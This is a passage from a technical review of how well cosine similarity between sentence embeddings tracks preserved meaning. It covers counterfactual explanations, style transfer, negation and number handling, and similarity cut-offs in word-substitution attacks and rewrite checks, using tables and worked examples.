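A copy with a content score of 1 and a style score of 0 gets 0 overall. This removes the reward for copying, but an edit can still lose content points for making the change we asked for.

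Word overlap has the same weakness. *MUtE* (2026) describes a method for changing the gender in short biographical sentences, such as "She participated in projects concerning data analysis". Returning that sentence unchanged would match six of the seven words in the correct answer. According to the paper, competing methods got inflated overlap scores because they mostly copied the original.

Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, propose a correction for a related task, rewriting the end of a story after an earlier event has changed. They warn that overall similarity may overvalue the parts that stay the same, so they subtract the output's similarity to the original:

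Δ = M(output, target) − M(output, original)

M can be any similarity measure, and the target is a correct rewrite by a person. For the film review, let M be the share of matching words and the target be the "dreadful" edit. Δ is then 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 for an unchanged review and 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the correct edit. The edit that also changes the running time gets 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so Δ does not distinguish it from the correct edit. Girard and Piccardi also report M(output, target) + Δ, which is 1.1 for the correct edit and 1.0 for the one with the extra mistake. The drawback is that a person must write a target for every text.

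### One number under several names

Wang and colleagues introduced iFlip in January 2026 and measured minimality by cosine similarity. On average, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to the competing methods and lowered similarity by 4.95%. They call this a better balance between validity and minimality.

Similarity differs widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The version that scored only 0.460 on news stories scored 0.896 on movie reviews, higher than any competing method with the same generator, while flipping the classifier's prediction on every review. One likely reason is that a review's opinion can be reversed without changing its description of the film's plot and cast.

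FIZLE with Qwen3-32B as the generator had the highest similarity for news in the comparison, 0.864. It also had the lowest flip rate, 16.4%, so its edits looked minimal mostly because they changed too little to flip the prediction.

A small user study supports this. Three people rated edits to 10 news stories on a six-point scale. They gave iFlip an average of 5.13 for overall satisfaction and FIZLE 2.93, although iFlip's news edits had lower similarity scores than FIZLE's with all three generators. One recurring fault in the competing methods was changing only some of the mentions of a person or organisation. Such an edit keeps more of the original text, so it will often score higher on similarity than a complete one. Three raters and 10 stories are too few to establish how common this is.

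Kalyvas and colleagues also list cosine similarity under minimality, but describe it as capturing "meaning preservation beyond lexical overlap". The two descriptions lead to different readings of their results. On movie reviews, similarity and the flip rate both rose with model size. Similarity did not rise in the same way on e-SNLI's pairs of statements, where Kalyvas and colleagues explain that changing the answer often means changing who is involved or what they are doing. If we read the score as meaning preservation, the larger models seem to have made little progress on e-SNLI, even though the task didn't require them to preserve the whole meaning.

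Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same similarity score for two opposite tasks. In one experiment, they asked language models to edit a text so that its label would change. In another, they asked for harder versions of the text with the same label. They treat higher similarity as better in both. For news stories, GPT-4o's average similarity was 0.41 when the label had to change and 0.83 when it had to stay the same. The prompts also differed in other ways, but at least some of this gap must come from the requested label change.

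### Paraphrases as a control

A paraphrase used as a control should have the same meaning as the original. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of each original question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap had. The paraphrases changed 14.1% of the answers, which was not a statistically significant difference from the gender swap. Without this control, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence that the model was sensitive to gender. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrases changed 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

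Rerunning the unedited prompt gives a baseline for random variation, but this is not enough here. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model on a second medical dataset. The edit had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt in 14 of them, and a larger effect than a paraphrase in only two of those 14.

The comparison depends on paraphrases that keep the original meaning, and Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to do so. Suppose new wording alone changes 8% of a model's answers, and a gender swap changes 14%. Faithful paraphrases would reveal the 6-point difference. But if careless paraphrases also dropped some symptoms, and this changed another 6% of the answers, both figures would be 14% and the comparison would miss a real effect of gender.

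A paraphrase that drops one symptom from a long case description may still be very similar to it overall. A high similarity score correctly reflects the small size of the edit, but if the paraphrase is used as a control, the missing symptom can be enough to ruin the comparison.

### Scoring a search with its own target

In *Why Are You Wrong?*, Preintner, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models that read a description and choose which of two 3D objects it fits. They took 1,000 descriptions that had led the models to the wrong object and searched for similar wordings that would lead to the right one. In one case, changing "small" to "short" was enough, which suggests the model connected "short" more closely with height.

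Their search repeatedly combined and altered candidate descriptions, keeping those with the highest total of two scores:

fitness = flip score + cosine similarity

The flip score rises as the model gets closer to choosing the right object, then stops rising once the model chooses it. Among successful candidates, the search therefore returns the one with the highest similarity. Preintner and colleagues then reported average cosine similarity as one measure of result quality.

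A high average similarity score is weak evidence that the descriptions kept their meaning if the search selected them by that score. Suppose 100 candidates keep the meaning equally well. The encoder will still give them slightly different scores, and the search will choose the highest. Part of that score reflects the encoder's quirks, which the search can exploit more as it tries more candidates. A high average therefore shows that the search is good at finding high scores. Testing whether it also keeps the meaning requires a measure that the search did not use.

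Preintner and colleagues saw this problem and added a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini. It rated the similarity of each pair of descriptions on a seven-level scale from "equivalent" to "unrelated", and also checked the grammar. They ran it five times on each pair and took the most frequent answer. These are some of the results for one of the three models they explained:

| Method | Average cosine similarity | Judged "dissimilar" | Judged grammatical |
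|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.786 | 75.5% | 18.9% |
| Optimised search, any replacement word | 0.851 | 75.8% | 15.8% |
| Optimised search, words suggested by Qwen | 0.846 | 46.1% | 38.7% |

Optimising raised the cosine similarity from 0.786 to 0.851, but the judge's assessments of similarity in meaning did not improve. Taking replacement words from a language model given the sentence changed those assessments considerably, but we detected no change in the cosine. For another of the explained models, the most common replacement in the any-word version was "not" for "has", which usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. Preintner and colleagues conclude that their similarity measure penalises unrelated words too little when the main parts of a description remain.

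No human checked the judge's ratings, and the judge read the descriptions without seeing the objects, so it could not tell whether a new description still fitted the right object. But the judge's ratings are better evidence than cosine similarity for comparing these methods, because the search could not exploit errors in them.

### Evidence from text style transfer

Researchers on text style transfer have long faced the same problem. They rewrite a text to make it more polite, formal or positive, say, while keeping the rest of its content. Many measure how well the content is preserved by comparing the embeddings of the two versions, and several studies have checked such scores against human ratings.

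*Style Transfer in Text* (2017) includes an early check of an embedding score against human ratings. Three people rated how similar the two sentences were in each of 200 pairs, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the score was 0.57. This supports the score as a measure of similarity, but the raters did not judge whether everything except the style had survived.

Later checks were patchy. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) suggested masking the words that carry the style before comparing the texts. In the film review, masking "wonderful" and "dreadful" would make the one-word edit identical to the original. On average, masking improved the agreement between that study's best-performing distance measure and human judgments. But *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) pointed out that the study reported results only for texts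 with the style words masked or removed, and that another large study had not tested the output of any model.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested model output. For changes of sentiment in English, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of preserved content, and masking reduced this to 0.36. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was just 0.27 without masking. It may be lower because cosine similarity picks out a few outputs that lost most of their content but orders the others poorly. For removing toxic language from English texts, the ordinary correlation was only 0.28.

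In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) suspected that existing test data made similarity scores look more reliable than they are. A system's bad outputs may get both the style and the content wrong, while its good outputs often happen to stay close to the original. Similarity scores can then agree with human judgments without distinguishing intended changes from mistakes.

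They built a test set of 500 rewrites to break that link. Each original had one rewrite that changed the style strongly but was supposed to keep the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. For example, the rewrites had to make "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. In the first, the two presidents strengthened important ties over lunch. In the second, the Chinese president enjoyed lunches with the Brazilian first lady. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content.

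The table shows how cosine similarity and Llama 3 70B's ratings each correlate with human ratings. Llama received the original, the rewrite and the name of the intended style, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the rewrite preserved the original's content.

| Texts | Cosine similarity | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of existing systems, average of five datasets | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Reference rewrites by people, average of three datasets | 0.46 | 0.59 |
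| New test set, all 500 rewrites | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| New test set, 50 changes of sentiment | −0.50 | 0.80 |

The two measures look equally good on existing systems' output. On the new test set, cosine similarity had no overall relation to the human ratings, and for sentiment changes it tended to score rewrites higher when people rated them lower.

Pauli and colleagues designed their test to be hard for similarity scores, so the correlation of 0.01 is not an estimate of how cosine similarity performs on ordinary text. They also used only one sentence encoder, and 50 texts are too few to estimate the value for sentiment precisely. But the hard cases closely resemble those that matter for counterfactuals. An explainer that changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" and also alters the running time has made the intended change and a mistake in the same short sentence. Telling the two apart requires knowing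 which change was intended, and cosine similarity takes no account of that.

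## What the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings responds to

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, so what it measures depends on how the encoder turns text into a vector. Developers train the encoder to do this using examples of texts that belong together.

### How encoders learn which texts are related

The usual method is contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, and adjust the encoder until the two texts in a pair get similar embeddings and texts from different pairs get dissimilar ones. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) gives the standard training loss, called InfoNCE:

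loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a text and its partner, and each sᵢ⁻ is the similarity between the text and an unrelated one. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. Training lowers the loss by raising s⁺ relative to the other similarities.

If a text has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.6 to a single unrelated text, with τ = 0.05, the difference divided by τ is 4 and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.018. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference. Training therefore teaches the encoder to rank the partner first, but it doesn't give a score of 0.8 a fixed meaning.

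An encoder treats texts as related according to the pairs it was trained on. SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers used in *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), was trained on citations. A paper that refutes an earlier one normally cites it, so this training can give two papers with opposite conclusions similar embeddings. E5, a family of general-purpose encoders, was trained on a large and varied collection of text pairs, described in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*.

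The choice of unrelated texts also affects what the encoder learns. If developers draw them at random, nearly all will be about something else, so the encoder can identify the partner by its subject alone. For a review that praises the acting in a film, the alternatives might be a recipe and a football report. Such training does little to separate "wonderful" from "dreadful" unless the developers add reviews of the same film with the opposite opinion.

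### From near vectors to the same meaning

Researchers who use the similarity check infer from similar embeddings that two texts have the same meaning. The assumption behind the check, that a good encoder gives similar embeddings to texts with the same meaning, is reasonable, but it does not support this inference because the encoder may also give similar embeddings to texts with different meanings.

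Suppose we have 50 faithful rewrites of some texts and 50 rewrites that reverse an important fact. If 45 of the faithful rewrites and 40 of the reversals score above 0.9, only 45 of the 85 high-scoring rewrites are faithful. That is 53%, hardly better than the 50% we would get by choosing rewrites at random. So even when faithful rewrites usually score high, a high score is good evidence of the same meaning only if texts with different meanings rarely get one.

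### Negations and antonyms

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that contradictory sentences could score higher than similar ones. They trained several kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million biomedical articles. The best model's scores correlated strongly with experts' ratings of sentence similarity (0.82). But its average cosine was only 0.65 for pairs that the experts considered highly similar, compared with 0.93 for pairs that differed by a negation and 0.97 for pairs that differed by an antonym.

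All six models that Blagec and colleagues tested this way gave the contradictory pairs a higher average similarity than the similar pairs, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.979 for negated pairs and 0.971 for similar ones in one model). The three groups contained only 11, 13 and 7 pairs, and Blagec and colleagues urged caution. The contradictory pairs probably scored higher because negating a sentence keeps nearly all its words, whereas paraphrasing it replaces many of them. Frias (2026) makes this argument in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* and finds that the strongest encoders do much better when the reversal and the paraphrase share the same number of words with the original.

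*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found the same problem in general-purpose encoders newer than the models in the 2019 study. In one example, people rated the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders gave the headline a higher similarity to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One of the eight gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

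Cao then tested this on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". The table shows how often the first sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair, averaged over the encoders.

| Human rating of the original pair | First sentence closer to its negation |
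|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (dissimilar) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (very similar) | 23% |

The first row does not indicate a failure, because "The horse is not white" is more closely related to "The horse is white" than a sentence about cooking is. The last row is more worrying, because the negation was rated more similar to the original sentence than even a very close paraphrase was in almost a quarter of cases.

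An encoder's similarity scores can correlate well with the human ratings even if it handles negation badly, because, as Cao points out, the rating scale doesn't mention negation. On this scale, 0 means that two sentences have different topics, and the higher levels describe how many details they share. The eight general-purpose encoders in the main test had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

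Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, reached a similar result with a wider range of models, including large language models. They expected sentence embeddings to move further apart when an edit introduced an antonym or a negation, but this didn't clearly happen in any of the models.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which reversing a claim lowers the cosine similarity less than slightly strengthening it. The example uses the SONAR encoder and a 44-word sentence about university grants, which stated that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The first edit adds two words and the second adds one, so the scores follow the number of added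 words better than the change in meaning. Kersting and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a known problem, so it doesn't show how often SONAR makes such errors.

### Information that has little effect on the score

A sentence and its negation can have a high cosine similarity even when their embeddings encode the negation. Cosine similarity sums contributions from hundreds of coordinates, and the few that differ may contribute too little to change the score much.

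Suppose an encoder represented a sentence with three numbers, the first two for its subject and the third for whether it affirms or denies something.

| | Embedding | Cosine with original | Embedding with third number × 4 | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 4, 1) | 1 | (4, 4, 4) | 1 |
| Negation | (4, 4, −1) | 0.94 | (4, 4, −4) | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase | (4, 1, 1) | 0.86 | (4, 1, 4) | 0.90 |

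The sign of the third number distinguishes the negation perfectly, but in the original embeddings this number affects the cosine similarity so little that the negation scores higher than the paraphrase. Multiplying the number by 4 makes the paraphrase score higher.

Cao tried something similar with real encoders. He measured how much each coordinate helped to place paraphrases closer than negations, then gave more weight to the helpful ones. In the hardest test, the encoder had to choose the correct paraphrase from three sentences full of negations and antonyms. The general-purpose encoders averaged 59% with ordinary cosine similarity and 74% with weights learned from only 200 examples, compared with 33% for guessing. Since the encoders had not changed, they must already have contained information that ordinary cosine similarity used poorly.

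It is uncertain how general this information is. Weights that Cao learned from simple negations improved the average on the hard test by only about 2 points. The larger gain came from weights fitted to examples like those in the test, so it may partly reflect patterns particular to that test.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found much the same in CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space. Searching for an object and searching for its absence (such as "no umbrella") ranked photographs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In searches for an object's absence, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only about 12% of the time.

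They then split the query's embedding into a part that came from the named objects and a remainder. Giving the remainder more weight raised the success rate from 12% to about 66%, so it contained usable information about the negation. But for queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder favoured photographs containing the objects, and amplifying it didn't help. Some of an encoder's information about negation can therefore be wrong, not just weak.

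### Numbers and newer encoders

Newer encoders do not necessarily handle small but important differences better. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, on phrases such as "2 meters" and "5 kilograms", where the correct order of distances is clear.

In two encoders that were examined closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because the first two are written alike. Over the whole test, the encoders ordered an average of 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best encoder reached 75%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 69% and EmbeddingGemma 63%, while the much smaller and older encoder from the iFlip experiments scored 70%.

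Opitz and Michail also tested whether the right information was present in the embeddings but badly weighted, as was partly the case for negation. They fitted a regression to reweight the coordinates, but the average on new examples rose only from 67% to 68%. Either the embeddings contain little information about the size of a quantity, or extracting it takes more than reweighting.

Bare measurements are unusual inputs, and an encoder may do better when a number appears in a full sentence. Still, the results give little reason to trust cosine similarity to detect an edit that changes a film's running time from two hours to three.

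### When rescaling changes the cosine

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that cosine similarities in some models depend on an arbitrary choice that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

They studied linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model gives every user and every film an embedding, and predicts a user's interest by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If we multiply one coordinate by 10 for all users and divide the same coordinate by 10 for all films, the two changes cancel out:

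| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 3) | (2, 30) |
| Film A | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) |
| Predicted interest in A | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted interest in B | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0 | 0.98 |

The predictions are exactly the same, but the cosine similarity of the two films has risen from 0, which suggests they are unrelated, to (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.98, which suggests they are nearly identical.

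Whether this can happen depends on the training objective. Both objectives in the paper add a penalty for large numbers to the prediction error:

penalty 1 = λ‖ABᵀ‖²

penalty 2 = λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

X records which users chose which items, XA contains the users' embeddings, and B contains the items' embeddings. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rescaling A and B in opposite directions can change the cosines but leaves the product ABᵀ unchanged, so penalty 1 stays the same and training has no basis for choosing between the versions. In an extreme case, one choice of scale makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Penalty 2 applies to the two sets of embeddings separately, so rescaling changes it, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues add that it is still an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

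They expected deep networks to have similar problems but proved nothing about them. They also suggested training the model on cosine similarity itself as a remedy. Most sentence encoders are already trained this way, because the similarities in their training loss are cosines. If films A and B were unrelated texts in such training, a rescaling that moved their cosine from 0 to 0.98 would greatly increase the loss instead of leaving it unchanged.

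*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) is a reply to Steck and colleagues. It shows that fixing the length of the embeddings during training, but not afterwards, removes the freedom to rescale. Bouhsine accepts that their warning holds for recommender systems trained without this constraint.

Bouhsine proves that this training determines the cosines, but they still reflect whatever relation the training pairs represent. The proof therefore doesn't establish his further claim that the scores of encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships". The encoders in Cao's study, for instance, had trouble with negation even though contrastive training is standard for them.

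Replacing the cosine with straight-line distance would not help either. For embeddings of length 1, as Bouhsine shows, the two are related by a simple formula:

1 − cosine = ½ × (straight-line distance)²

The two measures therefore always rank texts in the same order.

### Length and position

Changing one word usually lowers the cosine similarity less in a long text than in a short one. Suppose an encoder gave each word a unit vector orthogonal to all the others and averaged these vectors. In a text with no repeated words, replacing one of 10 words with a new one would give a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, and replacing one of 100 would give 0.99. Real encoders take context into account, so the effect is less regular, but many also average over the words of a text. Adding a word such as "not" to a long passage can therefore reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding.

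Comparing average similarities between datasets is therefore risky. For example, if the movie reviews in the iFlip experiments were longer than the news stories, their length may partly explain why edits to the reviews scored higher.

Length can also raise the similarity of unrelated texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths, then calculated the average similarity between different comments.

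| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |

With a third encoder, mpnet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. BGE and mpnet, unlike DeBERTa, were trained to compare sentences, so this training does not always prevent the effect.

The effect had misled Liu in an earlier study, which used DeBERTa and suggested that conservatives' comments had become more alike after late 2022 relative to liberals' comments. To test that result, Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection to its author, date or subject. The replacements reproduced 81% of the apparent difference.

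*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that long texts crowd together because an encoder has to combine different ideas into one embedding, not because of length itself. Repeating a sentence makes a text longer without adding ideas, and averaging its embedding with an identical one changes nothing. Liu and Shu's longer excerpts contained more ideas as well as more words, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no coordinates in another encoder that varied with length strongly enough to affect the cosine much. This result and the one for mpnet suggest that researchers need to test the effect on the encoder they use.

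Cosine similarity also depends on where a text is edited. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Edits at the beginning reduced the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than edits at the end. An explainer that tends to edit the last sentence of a review could therefore appear to make smaller changes than one that edits the first.

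A word's frequency can also affect its embedding. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) examines BERT's embeddings of individual words in context. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but a test based on cosine similarity classified only 25% that way. The study did not cover whole sentences, so it is only indirect evidence about the scores used for counterfactuals.

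### Different encoders use different scales

Liu and Shu found that the cosine similarity of two random Reddit comments averaged 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A score of 0.9 with DeBERTa is therefore below the average for a random pair.

One reason for such differences is the temperature in the training loss. With τ = 0.05, a gap of 0.2 between the partner and the unrelated text gave a loss of 0.018. With τ = 0.01, a gap of only 0.04 gives the same loss, so training can succeed even when all the scores lie in a narrow range. The page for *e5 small v2*, one of the E5 encoders, gives the low temperature as the reason its scores mostly lie between 0.7 and 1. In an online discussion, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, one of E5's developers said the team had chosen 0.01 instead of the more usual 0.05 because it seemed to improve the ranking.

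*Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) shows how much similarity scales can differ between encoders on a single task, finding sentences that contain particular folklore motifs. The midpoint between the average score for matching sentences and the average for the rest was 0.25 with Nvidia's encoder and 0.77 with one based on Google's T5. Average similarities of 0.7 in one paper and 0.8 in another therefore don't show which method changed its texts less, unless both papers used the same encoder on comparable texts.

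Rescaling each encoder's scores so that random pairs average 0 and identical texts score 1 would make them easier to compare across encoders. But it would not change the order of any one encoder's scores, so a negation that scored higher than a paraphrase would still do so.

### What a high or low score can still show

Cosine similarity carries information about meaning. The correlation of 0.87 in Cao's study came from sentence pairs that ranged from unrelated to equivalent, and the scores separated these broad levels well. The scores were much less reliable when both candidates were close to the original, as counterfactuals usually are.

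A cosine similarity far above the encoder's average for random pairs of texts is good evidence that the edit kept the subject and much of the wording. It would help to rule out an explainer that replaced every film review with an unrelated sentence such as "The soup was cold". But the edit could still have dropped a "not", changed a number or named the wrong person.

A score near the random average is a strong sign that an edit discarded most of the original content, and such edits are worth checking. A moderately low score is harder to interpret. With one encoder, the polar bear paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation scored 0.94, although the paraphrase was closer in meaning to the original.

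When two explainers edit the same texts and researchers measure similarity with the same encoder, a large difference in average similarity probably means that one explainer changed the texts more than the other. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily come from the position of the edits or the number of words added. In the SONAR example, the sentence with the opposite meaning scored 0.02 higher.

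## Similarity cut-offs and more direct checks of meaning

Researchers and software developers often turn cosine similarity into a yes-or-no test. They choose a cut-off t and accept an edited text x′ only if

cos(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ t

where E(x) is the encoder's embedding of x. A fixed cut-off assumes that faithful rewrites score higher than rewrites that change the meaning. It also assumes that one value of t separates the two groups for every text and every kind of edit.

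*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how language models respond to reworded instructions, reports an average similarity of 0.93 for its reworded prompts and compares this with a commonly used threshold of 0.80. A score of 0.93 would mean little with some encoders, because even random pairs of texts score almost as high. The researchers also had people check whether the prompts still set the same task, which is much better evidence.

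### Cut-offs in word-substitution tests

Adversarial attacks on text classifiers have used such cut-offs for years. A word-substitution attack swaps words for supposed synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes. The change exposes a mistake only if the text's meaning has stayed the same; otherwise the new prediction may be correct. Many attacks therefore discard any swap that lowers the sentence similarity below a cut-off.

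In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had people check the output of two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and the classifier reasonably changed its label from positive to negative, since the new wording is negative.

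Ten people rated each example from 1 to 5 for whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

They then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9. They also tried sentence similarity cut-offs from 0.95 to 0.99 and asked people to rate the results. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the changed text kept its meaning. The table compares the original attack with the stricter one.

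| Dataset | Average rating, original | Average rating, stricter | Successful attacks, original | Successful attacks, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's apparent successes had depended on a lenient filter. (The stricter version also included a grammar checker, but removing it raised the success rates by only about 1 percentage point.)

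The 0.98 cut-off should not be adopted as a general standard, because Morris and colleagues found it for one encoder and one kind of edit, after a filter on individual words had already removed many bad swaps. The word filter had a larger effect than the sentence cut-off. On the film-review sentences, removing the sentence cut-off raised the success rate from 10.6% to 28.7%, while removing the word cut-off raised it to 52.9%.

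In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the sentence-similarity cut-off on its own. They took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten words, using a single type of replacement each time. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as true synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their cut-offs around 0.85 or lower. The scores for the different types overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate valid replacements from invalid ones.

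A higher cut-off can also favour the wrong edits. The highest similarities in this experiment came from changes of grammatical form, such as "recommends" for "recommend". These keep the meaning but usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

Word embeddings did better with antonyms, because the attacks used a version that developers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. These embeddings separated antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly, but were much worse at rejecting synonyms of the wrong sense. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it".

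The effect of a cut-off depends on which texts are compared as well as on its value. An attack called BAE required a similarity of at least 0.936, but it compared each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original. A cosine of 0.936 is an angle of about 20.6 degrees, so four steps of that size in the same direction would add up to 82.4 degrees and lower the similarity to the original to 0.13. Real edits are unlikely to drift that far, but the cut-off doesn't prevent it.

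### Varying meaning and word overlap separately

In August 2026, Frias published a measurement study of similarity checks in working software. One check was meant to detect whether a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning, and it flagged any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. For example, replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a similarity of 0.9608.

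The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything. The usual way to score such a check is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful rewrites accepted + share of changed meanings rejected)

Approving everything gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. The cut-off was clearly too low, since all 56 changes scored at least 0.832. But raising it would not have helped much, because balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58 even when Frias chose the cut-off using the test texts themselves. In one set of texts, rewrites that weakened an obligation, for example by replacing "must" with "should", all scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

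However, reversals usually keep more of the original wording than faithful restatements do. Frias measured word overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. The film review from the previous sections, "The acting was wonderful and the film ran two hours", likewise has an overlap of 8/10 = 0.80 with the "dreadful" edit and 2/16 = 0.13 with the paraphrase.

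If we compare only these two kinds of rewrite, we can't tell whether a score responds to the meaning or the wording. Frias therefore used a two-by-two design, which the film review can illustrate:

| | Same meaning | Opposite opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared words | "The acting was superb and the film ran two hours." | "The acting was dreadful and the film ran two hours." |
| Few shared words | "The performances were superb, and the movie lasted 120 minutes." | "The performances were awful, and the movie lasted 120 minutes." |

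Reading across a row shows the effect of meaning, and reading down a column shows the effect of wording. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on 80 pairs, made from four such versions of 10 sentences for each of two tasks.

The results are AUROCs, which measure how well a score ranks cases without using any cut-off:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The AUROC here is the share of pairs, each made up of one faithful rewrite and one reversal, in which the faithful rewrite scores higher. For example, if two faithful rewrites score 0.95 and 0.75 and two reversals score 0.90 and 0.70, the faithful rewrite scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means every reversal scored above every faithful rewrite.

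| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reversals with many shared words against restatements with few, all nine set-ups | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| All reversals and faithful rewrites, with overlap held constant, all nine set-ups | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| Full reversals against paraphrases with equally many shared words, two best encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |

In the first comparison, which resembles what people naturally write, the ranking was almost completely backwards. The last row shows that embeddings from the best encoders contain some usable information about reversals, but a researcher who used only texts like those in the first comparison would conclude that embeddings contain none.

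### Why good rankings did not make good cut-offs

Frias also tried five cut-offs from existing software and products, between 0.30 and 0.95, on every set-up and both tasks. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525 and no result exceeded 0.700, even though the set-ups included the two encoders that ranked reversals and paraphrases well.

Both findings can hold because the good rankings compare rewrites with the same overlap, whereas a cut-off has to work for all of them at once. Here is an invented example:

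| | Faithful rewrite | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Many shared words | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Few shared words | 0.80 | 0.74 |

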